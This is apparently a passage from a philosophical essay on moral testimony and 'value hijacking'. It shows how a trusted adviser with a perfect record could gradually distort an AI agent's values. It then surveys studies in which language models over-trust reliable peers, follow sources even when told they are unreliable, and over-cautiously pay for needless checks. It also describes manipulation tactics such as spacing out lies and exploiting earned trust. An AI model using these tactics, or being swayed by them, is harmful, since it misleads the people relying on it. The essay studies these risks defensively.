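The adviser doesn't have to bring the herders' weight all the way to zero. If the herders have weight w and the other two groups share the rest equally, the change in the agent's score, in percentage points, is

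100 × (1 − w) − 80 = 20 − 100w

This is positive when w is below 0.2. An agent that had come to give the herders a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.33 would still judge the month's advice a success.

The report can also lead the agent to trust the adviser's later moral advice. The zero-evidence gate kept the adviser's wheat record from counting toward moral questions because nobody had checked its moral claims. The agent now believes that it has checked one and found it correct, so the gate opens. Since the adviser's record on both subjects is perfect, Xia and Wang's formula gives it an estimated moral reliability of 1.0. But the report is no evidence that the advice was good, because if the adviser can always change the agent's aims to match its advice, bad advice will produce a favorable report as reliably as good advice.

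Scoring the advice by the aims the agent had before hearing it would expose the grain adviser, but it would also count against an adviser who improved the agent's values. Suppose the agent had always ignored the herders, and an honest adviser persuaded it to treat all three groups equally. The agent's score would fall from 100% to 80% under its old aims and rise from 67% to 80% under its new ones. The grain adviser's advice also lowers the score under the old aims and raises it under the new ones, so neither score distinguishes the honest adviser from the hostile one.

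McGrath's suggestion for building a moral record has a similar weakness. In a passage that Pierson and Gibert quote, she imagines two people who often disagree about moral issues. If one of them usually comes around to the other's view after more reflection, experience or discussion, it may become reasonable to expect the other to be right about their current disagreements too. This works well if the reflection is independent. But a hostile adviser who is good at changing minds will build the same record, because the agent will count each successful manipulation as a time when the adviser was right.

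In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey makes a related objection to the idea that people may treat someone as an authority if the resulting beliefs would survive their own careful reflection. Someone raised among white supremacists could reflect as carefully as possible and still endorse what the group teaches, because that reflection relies on beliefs the group has shaped.

Even long historical records have some of this problem. Pierson and Gibert point out that utilitarians were early to support many causes that later became widely accepted. Jeremy Bentham defended animals, for example, and John Stuart Mill defended women's rights. McGrath agrees that this record counts in favor of utilitarianism, though she would want to compare it with the records of other schools. But later generations judge the record, and utilitarians helped shape their values. A hostile adviser could also try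 to claim this record by calling itself a utilitarian.

The agent might do better by judging how its aims changed. Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that people often have good reason to trust their future selves on a moral question. Someone deciding how much to give to charity might gather facts, think about similar cases, look for bias in their own thinking, and talk to people they respect. Afterward they are more likely to be right than when they started. They expect this in advance, they usually believe it afterward, and a third party would probably agree. They can often name what they had missed, such as a fact or a moral consideration.

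Lohmar is defending the possibility of moral expertise, but these points also support the test in the definition of value hijacking, which is whether the agent would accept the way its aims changed. An agent that ignores the herders might still agree to visit them, hear their case and think it over, even though its old aims would reject the conclusion. It wouldn't agree to the trader's method. Afterward, the agent should also be able to say what it learned about the herders. If it can say only that the adviser told it they don't matter, the only visible support for the change is the adviser's word.

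This test can separate the honest adviser from the hostile one in the grain example. It is harder to apply when the adviser chooses which facts the agent gathers and whom the agent talks to. It also assesses one change at a time, so passing it doesn't show that the adviser will be right about the next question.

### Easy cases as a test

An agent can also establish a source's moral record by testing it on questions whose answers the agent already knows. In one of Sliwa's examples, a man sees a child drowning and wonders whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Almost anyone can tell whether an answer to that question is right. The agent could ask the source many such questions and trust it on harder ones if it does well. This would avoid the problem in the fifth premise, because an agent who can check answers to easy questions may still be unable to answer hard ones. Nguyen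 describes someone who knows that they often misjudge what is racially insensitive, and who trusts a friend on that subject because the friend judges well in the areas they both understand.

Easy questions are a quick way to identify a guesser, as the wheat forecasts were, but they are much less useful for distinguishing an expert from an ordinary decent person, because both get most of them right. Cholbi notes that nearly everyone knows there is something wrong with lying, hurting people and breaking promises. Suppose a moral expert gets 99% of easy questions right and an ordinary person gets 97%. The expert is then only (0.99/0.97)²⁰, or about 1.5, times as likely as the ordinary person to get twenty in a row right.

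Easy moral questions can't be used to distinguish an honest expert from a sleeper source if the sleeper knows the right answers and has no reason to withhold them. The adviser loses nothing by saying that the child matters more than the suit. The wheat forecasts required some skill or inside information, but a program could pass an easy moral test by repeating what most people have already written.

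The test protects the agent on the questions it contains. If the agent's list includes "Do the herders' interests matter?", the adviser must either say yes or fail. A careful adversary would say yes and then recommend a small cut in the herders' share, and whether to make that cut is not an easy question. It would mislead the agent only on subjects where the agent is unsure, because that is where the agent defers.

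The agent can improve the test by choosing easy questions that the adviser would prefer to answer wrongly. It could ask whether the reserve should refuse to sell grain to traders while anyone the reserve serves is hungry, and make clear that it will act on the answer. An adviser that plans to buy the herders' grain would then have to give up the purchase to pass. A correct answer would therefore be better evidence than twenty answers about drowning children. But an adviser that expects to gain more later may accept the loss, as Sobel's enemy does.

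## Accepting a source's facts without accepting its values

An adviser can build a good moral record while waiting to exploit it, so the agent might do better to limit what the adviser can influence, however good its record. One proposal is to let a trusted source change the agent's beliefs about facts and about how to achieve its existing goals, but not the agent's final aims, which are the things it wants for their own sake.

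Decision theory offers an exact version. An agent values an action a by adding up its possible outcomes o:

value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is how good the agent considers that outcome. Claims about facts and claims about means both concern P. Under the proposal, testimony can change P but never U.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, divides moral deference along similar lines. In *empirical* deference, someone accepts that eating meat is wrong because the adviser knows more about how much animals suffer. In *derivative* deference, someone asks a priest to weigh values they already share, such as honesty against honoring one's parents. In *foundational* deference, someone goes to the priest to acquire a new value that doesn't follow from any they already had. Howell finds each kind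 more troubling than the one before, and the proposal forbids only foundational deference.

### Two sentences taken apart

Suppose a health adviser tells an agent, "Policy A will prevent 200 deaths and is the responsible choice." The first half is a factual claim. "Responsible" could be instrumental, meaning that Policy A best serves the agent's aims, or normative, meaning that the agent ought to have aims that favor Policy A.

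Suppose the agent wants to prevent as many deaths as possible. It thinks Policy A has a 50% chance of preventing 200 deaths and will otherwise prevent none, while Policy B will certainly prevent 150. Policy A's expected total is 100, so the agent prefers Policy B. If the adviser then says Policy A will work, and the adviser's estimated reliability is 0.95, Olsson's formula raises the 50% to 95% and the expected total to 190. The agent switches to Policy A, having worked out for itself that this is the responsible choice.

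Suppose Policy A would also close the herders' roads and cause 80 deaths among them. The first half of the adviser's sentence is still true, but Policy A's expected total falls to 110, so Policy B is better by the agent's own aims. Only someone who gave the herders less weight would call Policy A responsible. An agent that accepted the whole sentence would act on that lower weight without noticing. An agent that separates the factual claim from the value judgment has a reason to ask what else the policy does, though it still has to find out about the roads.

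"You should have the operation" is harder to separate into facts and values because "should" combines them. Suppose that a patient would live eight years without a voice after throat surgery, or five years with a voice if they refuse it. Let v be the value to the patient of a year without a voice, as a fraction of an ordinary year. Surgery is better if 8v > 5, that is, if v > 0.625. A singer for whom v is 0.5 should refuse, and someone for whom v is 0.9 should accept. The surgeon's expertise covers the survival figures, but not v. If the surgeon has asked about v, accepting the advice is derivative deference. If not, the surgeon has used their own v, and the patient may not realize it. The patient can avoid this problem by asking for the two survival figures instead.

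A source can still do harm when an agent accepts only its factual claims, because a lie about the facts can also cause people to starve. But an agent whose aims are intact will correct its mistake once it learns the truth.

The agent also has to know which of its aims are final. Suppose it cares about the herders for their own sake, but its charter gives regional peace as the reason for feeding them. The adviser can truthfully point out that the herders are too few to threaten anyone. If the agent goes by the charter, it will treat the herders' welfare as a means that is no longer needed, and drop one of its final aims.

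### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a term *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an official corrupt is saying that the official misused their position and also condemning them for it, and someone who calls a slaughterhouse humane is describing how it treats animals and also approving of that treatment.

If the adviser says that the herders' council is corrupt, the agent may record this as a fact and send less grain. But perhaps the council only sets aside a tenth of each delivery for guests, which the herders consider a duty of hospitality. The agent can protect itself by asking who took what, and under which rule. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, doubt that a neutral description can fully replace a thick term like "cruel", which both describes and evaluates, because someone who didn't share the concern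 behind the word wouldn't know how to apply it to new cases. But the agent needs only the facts about this council, not a description that could replace "corrupt" in every case.

Thick terms do more damage when they appear in the agent's own aims. Suppose the charter requires the reserve to feed everyone "in need", and the adviser says that the herders aren't in need because they could settle in a town. This narrows the meaning of "need", though it sounds like a fact about herders. If the agent accepts it, the charter no longer covers the herders, even though its wording hasn't changed. The agent could prevent this by writing examples into the charter, such as herders in the dry season. But examples would make the charter more rigid, because they fit badly when an unforeseen kind of hardship arises.

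### Values inside accurate reports

A sentence without evaluative words can still depend on values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

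Suppose the evidence gives a 20% probability that the herders will run out of food. Sending grain they don't need is a loss of 1 unit, and failing to send grain they do need is a loss of 19. The agent should send grain if 19p > 1 − p, that is, if the probability p of a shortage is above 5%. An adviser who considers a famine among herders no worse than a wasted delivery would use a threshold of 50%, and can sincerely report that there is no reason to expect a shortage. If the agent takes that report at face value, it will send nothing, although by its own aims it should send grain.

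Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for the agent, which should ask for the 20% instead of the conclusion. But Rudner had already pointed out that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what it is. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Calling a borderline slide harmless risks missing a danger, while calling it a tumor risks a false alarm, so values can affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Similarly, an adviser who surveys the herders must decide whether to count a family with a week's food as hungry.

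Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. For a source that follows this rule, the problem is mostly limited to borderline cases. A 90% chance of famine, for example, would exceed even the adviser's 50% threshold.

Selective reporting can do more harm. Suppose the reserve receives 40 urgent requests a month, 20 from herders and 10 each from towns and farms. The adviser forwards 12 of them, none from herders. All 12 are accurate, and none includes an evaluation or a judgment call. The agent still cares equally about all three groups, but it sends grain to the towns and farms because those are the people it knows are hungry.

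A random 12 of those requests would include about six from herders, and the chance of including none is about 1 in 44,000. If the agent knew that half the requests came from herders, it would notice the selection immediately, but it would have to get that count from someone else. At first only P is wrong. After a year of planning budgets and staffing around towns and farms, the agent may also care less about the herders if its concern follows its attention, as people's often does. A filter that blocks normative sentences would not prevent this, because there would be none to block.

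### Whether moral deference is wrong in itself

The proposal treats moral testimony as more dangerous than other testimony. Many philosophers also think it is worse, but mostly for reasons that would apply even if the adviser were honest. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions correctly, as Google Maps answers questions about routes. Relying on it still seems wrong to many people, including Howell. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills asks why, since it is hard to see why anyone should refuse moral testimony if moral knowledge exists, testimony can pass it on, and knowledge is always worth having.

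Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that moral testimony fails to give *understanding*. According to Howell's summary, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. An agent that knows the herders' interests matter, but only because someone told it so, won't know what to do when refugees arrive.

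*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that this is a reason not to settle for moral testimony, but not a reason to refuse it. Accepting reliable testimony shouldn't reduce the understanding a person already has, and may help them gain more. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. On Sliwa's view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong.

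The reply to Hills depends on the source being reliable. If the source may be hostile, accepting its testimony can destroy understanding. Suppose an agent feeds people because hunger is bad for whoever feels it. To disregard the herders, it would have to give up that reason or make an arbitrary exception to it. Hills's argument is stronger when the source may be hostile, because an agent that understands why it feeds people can see that the adviser's claim conflicts with its reason, while an agent that had merely memorized a list of groups to feed would see only a request to remove one.

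Howell thinks understanding is not the whole explanation, and illustrates this with two characters. Urkel has no moral intuitions, but he can work out what any set of moral principles implies. He gets his principles from Google Morals and can then justify everything he does. Ursula is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks. A virtue such as generosity combines beliefs with feelings, motives and habits, and a belief that someone holds only by deference has little connection to the rest of their character.

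A hostile adviser would much rather target Urkel than Ursula. It could change one of his principles and leave him to build a consistent system on it, and he would pass Cholbi's tests for inconsistent advice and unanswered objections. To change Ursula, it would have to change how she reacts to a hungry child. But this makes Howell's argument about how hard values are to change, not whether they are right. Someone who grew up despising herders would have matching feelings and habits, and an honest adviser would find that person just as hard to change.

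Howell calls manipulation "a bit of a red herring". He argues that even if a brain scanner could reveal an adviser's sincere moral beliefs, there would still be something wrong with simply adopting them. This is a good reason to think that fear of manipulation doesn't fully explain the unease about moral deference, but it doesn't give an agent without a scanner any reason to stop worrying about manipulation.

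Howell also sees a problem with deferring to one's past self. In his example, a person with moral amnesia learns that they used to think abortion was wrong and adopts that belief again for that reason. But for an agent that suspects hijacking, its own record from week eighteen may be the safest moral testimony available. Its earlier self had no plan to buy the herders' grain, so the main danger is that someone has altered the record.

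### The case for deferring

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong. Deferring to a moral expert can reduce that risk, so it is sometimes admirable and even required.

Suppose the agent gets 60% of hard moral questions right by itself and an honest expert gets 80% right. Deferring to the expert cuts the risk of error from 40% to 20%. If there is a 9% chance, as in the three-type calculation, that the adviser is an adversary who always gives the wrong answer, the risk from deferring is 0.91 × 0.2 + 0.09, or about 27%, and deferring is still better. If the chance of an adversary is 44%, the risk rises to about 55%, and the agent should rely on itself. The two options are equally risky when the chance is 25%.

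This treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an adversary will save its wrong answers for questions where they do the most damage. If its mistakes are ten times as harmful as ordinary ones, the break-even point falls from 25% to about 2%. Enoch's principle still applies to hostile sources, but it often implies that the agent should not defer.

Harman (2015) argues that moral uncertainty does not change what a person should do. On Harman's view, people should do what morality actually requires, and sincerely holding a false moral view does not excuse failing to do so. If Harman is right, an agent that starves the herders on trusted advice acts wrongly even if deferring seemed safer. Howell notes that people are reluctant to fully blame someone whose adviser deliberately misled them, but neither point helps an uncertain agent decide whom to believe.

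Enoch also explains why moral deference seems suspicious even when it is justified. Moral emotions usually respond to particular things, such as a child's hunger, rather than to the bare idea that something is wrong. Enoch's abstract doesn't mention it, but this difference also affects how easily a source can redirect an agent. If an agent's only aim is to do whatever is right, anyone it trusts to say what is right can redirect it. To redirect an agent that aims to keep people from going hungry, a source has to persuade it to abandon that aim, which is easier to notice.

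McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends the No Difference Thesis, that moral testimony can justify belief in the same way as any other testimony, and argues that both reductionist and non-reductionist theories support it. The thesis can be true even if the source is hostile, but then it gives the agent little help. Testimony of any kind stops justifying belief when the hearer has good reason to doubt the speaker, and an agent can usually test a wheat forecast more easily than a moral claim. The same standard can therefore justify believing what the adviser says about prices but not the adviser's moral claims about herders.

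Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, sees nothing objectionable in accepting moral advice from someone who knows the answer. In his example, a man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man could offer his floor, pay for a hotel, or ask a friend with a larger apartment to host the cousin. He doesn't know whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says the friend's couch is fine.

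Sreenivasan argues that this kind of deference doesn't require a special class of moral experts. Even if everyone has the same capacity for moral knowledge, some people have learned more than others, just as parents have learned more than their children. That seems right, and the man can sensibly take Gina's advice. But Sreenivasan stipulates that the man knows she is reliable. If she owned the hotel and told him that generosity required paying for it, he would have reason to ask someone else.

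Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore the middle position that moral testimony can never be a good basis for forming a moral judgment but can sometimes be a good reason to revise one, because it is evidence about how well the hearer has judged. On this view, the adviser's disagreement could make the agent less sure that the herders matter, but could not by itself justify the belief that they don't.

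This rule would stop a source from giving the agent a new aim, but the grain adviser only needs to weaken an existing one. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the herders matter and weights their needs by that confidence. If the adviser's doubts lower its confidence to 50%, the agent will give the herders' needs over a third less weight without having formed any new moral judgment.

When the agent has no time to investigate, it can use what Howell calls active deference, which means acting on advice without believing it. Howell's example is wearing the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion about whether it looks best. The agent could likewise follow an adviser's moral verdict for one urgent delivery. People could still die that week if the verdict is bad, but the agent's aims would not change.

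### Reasons instead of verdicts

Sources could also give the agent something to think about instead of a conclusion to accept. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) proposes this for AI systems that give moral advice. It compares the approach to pointing at the window instead of telling someone that it is raining, so that they rely on their own eyes and not on the speaker. An *authority machine* issues moral verdicts for users to follow, whereas an *inspiration machine* asks questions and offers considerations so that users reach their own conclusions.

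One advantage is that the speaker doesn't have to be sincere. Landes and colleagues describe Sonja, a biologist whose colleague Rahij always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij hadn't read the paper, but that doesn't matter, because she has seen the mistake for herself. The same is true of a good argument that the grain adviser makes in bad faith.

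Landes and colleagues favor "Socratic" advisers, which question the user. They are less enthusiastic about systems that recommend actions to fit the values a user enters. Those systems are close to the proposal of letting sources change P but not U. Landes and colleagues object that such a system doesn't prompt users to question their values, and may make them lazy because they think the moral work is finished. This is a real drawback of separation, since an agent that has always ignored the herders would get advice that helped it continue to do so.

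They cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play, as an example of how machines can suggest new ways of thinking. But Go players can test an idea by playing it and seeing who wins, while someone who gets a new moral idea from a machine usually has no such test.

In conversation, a source also chooses what to draw attention to. It could ask every week what the herders contribute to the reserve and never ask what they will eat in winter. Landes and colleagues accept that a pointed question can work as an assertion, as when a machine asks, "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?"

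Trust also affects which questions an agent thinks about. Landes and colleagues give a second version of the story in which Sonja laughs off Rahij's question about her statistical tests but takes the same question seriously from Billy, who has extensive training in statistics. They conclude that people will ignore an inspiration machine unless they regard it as worth listening to. The agent will therefore spend an evening on a question from a source with eighteen correct forecasts, but may not do so for a herder with no record.

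A source that can produce many arguments with little effort has a further advantage. Suppose the agent finds the flaw in 99% of bad arguments. An adversary that writes a thousand bad arguments and can predict how the agent will react can pick out the ten or so that the agent will accept and send only those. Reasons therefore protect the agent only to the extent that it can check the particular ones the adversary picks. Experiments can measure how often listeners check reasons at all.

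Even so, reasons are safer than verdicts, because a third party can examine a reason without having to trust the adviser who gave it.

### Slow conversion by ordinary conversation

In 2021 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated online whether anyone could defend against a patient version of this attack. Christiano had suggested that in a future full of persuasive AI, automated systems would read people's incoming messages first and warn them of the intended effects. Senders might also have to put up deposits or accept legal liability, which would make attacks costly.

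Dai asked how this would stop an attacker who told an AI assistant to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, until he came to believe some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. The assistant would also try not to set off his filters. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics.

Christiano answered that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead someone into error, an equally capable defender can predict it too. He also thought people could put off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. In the meantime, a person could tell their AI "not to treat untrusted data as evidence about what is good", and to base new moral conclusions on carefully chosen data. This resembles the separation proposal, but it applies to data from untrusted sources,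 and the grain adviser is trusted.

Christiano supported this with an argument. Let X be the judgment he would reach after ideal deliberation and X′ the judgment he actually reaches. His AI observes X′ and acts on X″, its best guess about X. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, he argued, the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move.

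Suppose an AI asks a man whether the herders matter, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that ideal deliberation would lead him to "no". Without interference, he says "no" 70% of the time if that is his ideal answer and 20% of the time if it isn't. When the AI hears him say "no", its estimate should rise from 20% to 0.14/0.30, or about 47%. Now suppose an attacker sends him a message that makes him say "no" 90% of the time in either case. An AI that doesn't know about the message will still move to 47%, while an AI that knows what the message does will stay at 20%, because his answer is no longer evidence of what his ideal answer would be.

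The argument seems correct, so the dispute is about whether a defender could know enough. Dai's attacker might rely on a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor his AI can detect. Dai thought they could detect it reliably only if they had solved *metaphilosophy*, the problem of which kinds of reasoning lead to true answers in philosophy. Suppose the AI mistakes the message for a good argument, one that persuades Christiano 90% of the time when "no" is the ideal answer but only 20% of the time when it isn't. His "no" would then raise the AI's estimate of the probability that "no" is ideal to about 53%, higher than if nobody had attacked him.

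Christiano himself listed some gaps, such as the lack of a definition of ideal deliberation and the possibility that an attacker knows things about other people that the defender doesn't. He also worked through an attack in which the attacker drafts several remarks that a person might naturally make and sends whichever pushes hardest toward its theory. After a few such remarks, the defender should notice that the conversation keeps favoring the same theory. But an honest conversation will also favor a correct theory, and the defender can't see the discarded drafts, so it may be unable to tell an attack from an honest conversation. The ten cuts to the herders' share raise the same difficulty.

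Dai also worried about what would happen if the filters worked. He imagined a filter that learns what each person would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that an attacker has compromised them. But people sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways for good reasons. Their own AI might then warn them that sharing the new idea would make a friend's AI suspicious and might get them blocked. Moral progress would depend on which ideas the filters could predict, and such a filter in eighteenth-century England might well have blocked Jeremy Bentham's remarks about animals. People might not be able to correct a bad filter either, because a proposal to improve it could look like another attack.

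Christiano said he would rather judge the effects of a message than guess whether its sender was compromised, so this wasn't the approach he had in mind. Judging effects helps with an unusual but sound argument if the defender can see that the argument is sound. If the defender can't, it has to choose between blocking a possible discovery and letting in a possible attack.

The two also disagreed about how much is at stake. In a related discussion, Dai thought that more than half of the future's potential value could easily be lost to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. Neither estimate is based on data. Christiano also said that the problem of manipulation didn't seem especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to cope with,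 and he compared it to computer security.

His advice to rely on carefully chosen data leaves the grain agent some room to improve its values. The agent can let any source raise a moral question and then look for the answer elsewhere, for instance by visiting the herders and talking to people who buy no grain. If it has already begun to trust the adviser on moral questions, it may choose people who agree with the adviser, so it would do better to decide whom to consult before the first Monday forecast.

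## How language models treat sources they have reason to trust

If the grain agent is a language model, researchers can test how it would respond to an adviser with a perfect record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They gave two small models math and coding problems along with the answers of two other agents, or *peers*. The models could also see how both peers had answered five earlier problems. One peer had been right every time and the other wrong every time, but the history didn't mark the correct answers, so the models had to work out which peer was reliable.

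Zhou and colleagues trained the models by rewarding correct final answers. One model, Qwen 2.5-3B, then solved 86.5% of the math problems when it could read both peers' reasoning. It might have learned which peer to trust, or it might only have been telling good solutions from bad ones.

A reversal test separates these explanations by having the peer with the perfect record answer wrongly and the peer with the bad record answer correctly. A model that relied on the records should have done much worse. Qwen's math score fell only to 81.1%, and its coding score rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%, so it was making almost no use of the histories. Its math score dropped to 48.7% when both peers answered wrongly, so it wasn't solving the problems independently either.

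### A method that works and can be exploited

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It can't skip the history, because it has nothing else to judge. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history.

They tried this on larger models with four peers, only one of them reliable. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

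| Model | Working alone | With profiles | With profiles, after the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

The 50-percentage-point fall in Gemini's accuracy shows both that the method works and that a peer can exploit it. Profiles can help Gemini only by changing which answer it picks, so if they can lead it to adopt a trusted peer's correct answer, they can also lead it to adopt a false one when that peer lies. If its accuracy had stayed at 96.7%, the profiles could not have been guiding its answers.

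GPT-5-mini lost little, although it named the reliable peer almost every time when asked. Zhou and colleagues think it also checks the answers itself and sometimes overrules the trusted peer. It gained less from the profiles too.

Whether profiles are worth using depends on q, the chance that the trusted peer has turned against the agent. Gemini scores 85.6 working alone. With profiles, its expected score is 96.7 − 50q, which is higher only if q is below about 22%. A sleeper source may betray the agent far less often than that, but it chooses which question to do it on.

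Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that explicit profiles could make agents rely too much on peers that have been reliable but later fail or become compromised, and that trust mechanisms might become "vectors for manipulation". Their test set had only 90 questions, so chance could explain GPT-5-mini's drop from 77 correct answers to 73, but it can't plausibly explain Gemini's drop from 87 to 42.

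Qwen 2.5-3B ignored its peers' track records, giving a peer that had always been right about as much weight as one that had always been wrong. Gemini 3 Flash trusted the record too much, following a reliable peer into errors that it would often have avoided alone. Some models also move toward a source's answer even after learning that the source is unreliable. Making the record more prominent helps a model that ignores it, but makes things worse for a model that already trusts it too much.

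### Checking less after a good record

A sleeper source benefits if its target stops checking. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured checking with a game in which four agents must escape from a room. Each agent knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team escapes when one agent submits all four correct answers. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, but if nobody submits, an agent chosen at random dies. Three agents were copies of the model being tested, and the fourth followed Chen's script.

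When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 for a version that couldn't remember earlier games. GPT-5.1 made 0.4, compared with 2.8 without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often with memory as without it, at 5.7 and 6.2 checks per game.

Checking a proven partner less is sensible in this game. The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario where the partner sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from indecision. But an agent that checks proven partners less will check a sleeper source least just before that source lies.

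Chen also had the partner fail twice after three reliable games. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game in this condition, compared with 4.9 when the partner had no history. The 2.5 average includes the games before the failures, so it understates the reaction to them. At the end of the run, Opus was also less suspicious of a partner that had started well than of one that had failed from the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the partner that had started well.

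The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner when it had failed in two consecutive games, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart, even though one of them was more recent. A source that spaces out its lies, as in an on-off attack, could therefore attract less suspicion than one that tells the same number in a row. Chen ran each of these schedules only ten times per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

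### Models that can trust appropriately

Models can avoid trusting a good record too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with imperfect partners. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, pay to test a partner or buy a backup. The models were told how partners behave and what everything costs, which was enough information to calculate the best choice for each decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice on all three decisions in 314 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

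Many of the mistakes came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test anyone, the models bought 108 tests between them, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046.

A model can also respond to evidence when it should, but by the wrong amount. Chu and Huang showed models pairs of histories that differed in how a partner had performed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were the best ones in only 31. In one pair, it bought a moderately protective contract after the partner succeeded and a fully guaranteed one after the partner failed. It should have bought no extra protection after the success and the moderate contract after the failure.

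These models were too cautious, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was too trusting in the reversal test. Part of the reason is probably that Chu and Huang explained how partners could fail, while nothing in the reversal test suggested that a peer with a perfect record might become unreliable. The grain agent has had no such warning either. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can use known odds of betrayal very well, but nobody can give the grain agent those odds.

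### Trusted speakers in Werewolf

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion. Wolves have good reason to accuse villagers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 games and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another. They showed the games to 40 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model played the part of a villager and rated the players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After reading the message, it reported how much its view had changed.

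When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 points if the accuser was a wolf. This similarity isn't in itself a mistake, because a model that wrongly trusts a wolf can't treat it differently from a trusted villager unless something in the message reveals that it is a wolf.

The models' view of the accuser is harder to defend. Their trust in a player they already trusted rose by about half a point merely because that player had made an unconfirmed accusation. In Olsson's model, an improbable claim instead lowers trust in its source somewhat. If models treat value claims the same way they treated the accusation, the adviser could gain trust by saying that the herders don't matter.

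Larger models were better at resisting accusations from wolves they already distrusted. Those with at least 30 billion parameters lowered their suspicion of the accused by 0.12 points, while the smallest models raised theirs by 0.30. Size didn't protect models against wolves they trusted, whose accusations raised the largest models' suspicion by 1.00 points. Yang and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by gaining a model's trust and then feeding it misleading content. They didn't test the leading closed models, and they reminded each model of its earlier rating, which may have affected how far the rating moved.

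### Trust that survives a bad record

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions and added sentences such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." They found that models moved toward the answer given by almost any source. The dog's opinion shifted Qwen 3.5 2B about as much as the opinion of a source known to be right 79% of the time should have. A professor's opinion shifted it more.

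They then described a predictor that is correct with a stated probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If the predictor is right 25% of the time, it does no better than chance and the model should ignore it. If it is right 0% of the time, the model should rule out the answer it predicts. The table shows how often two models chose the predicted answer.

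| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Ideal | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 25% | 49% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 78% | 96% |

Both models chose an answer far more often when told that a predictor who is never right had picked it. Gemma responded to that predictor almost as it did to a perfect one. Both models could process a direct denial, since they chose an option less often when a professor said it was *not* the answer. They even chose an answer slightly more often when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

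Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it for following hints from two sources, only one of which was informative. It learned to follow both. Real models may learn something similar if training rewards them for agreeing with users. But the language models in the experiment had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones respond to hints the same way.

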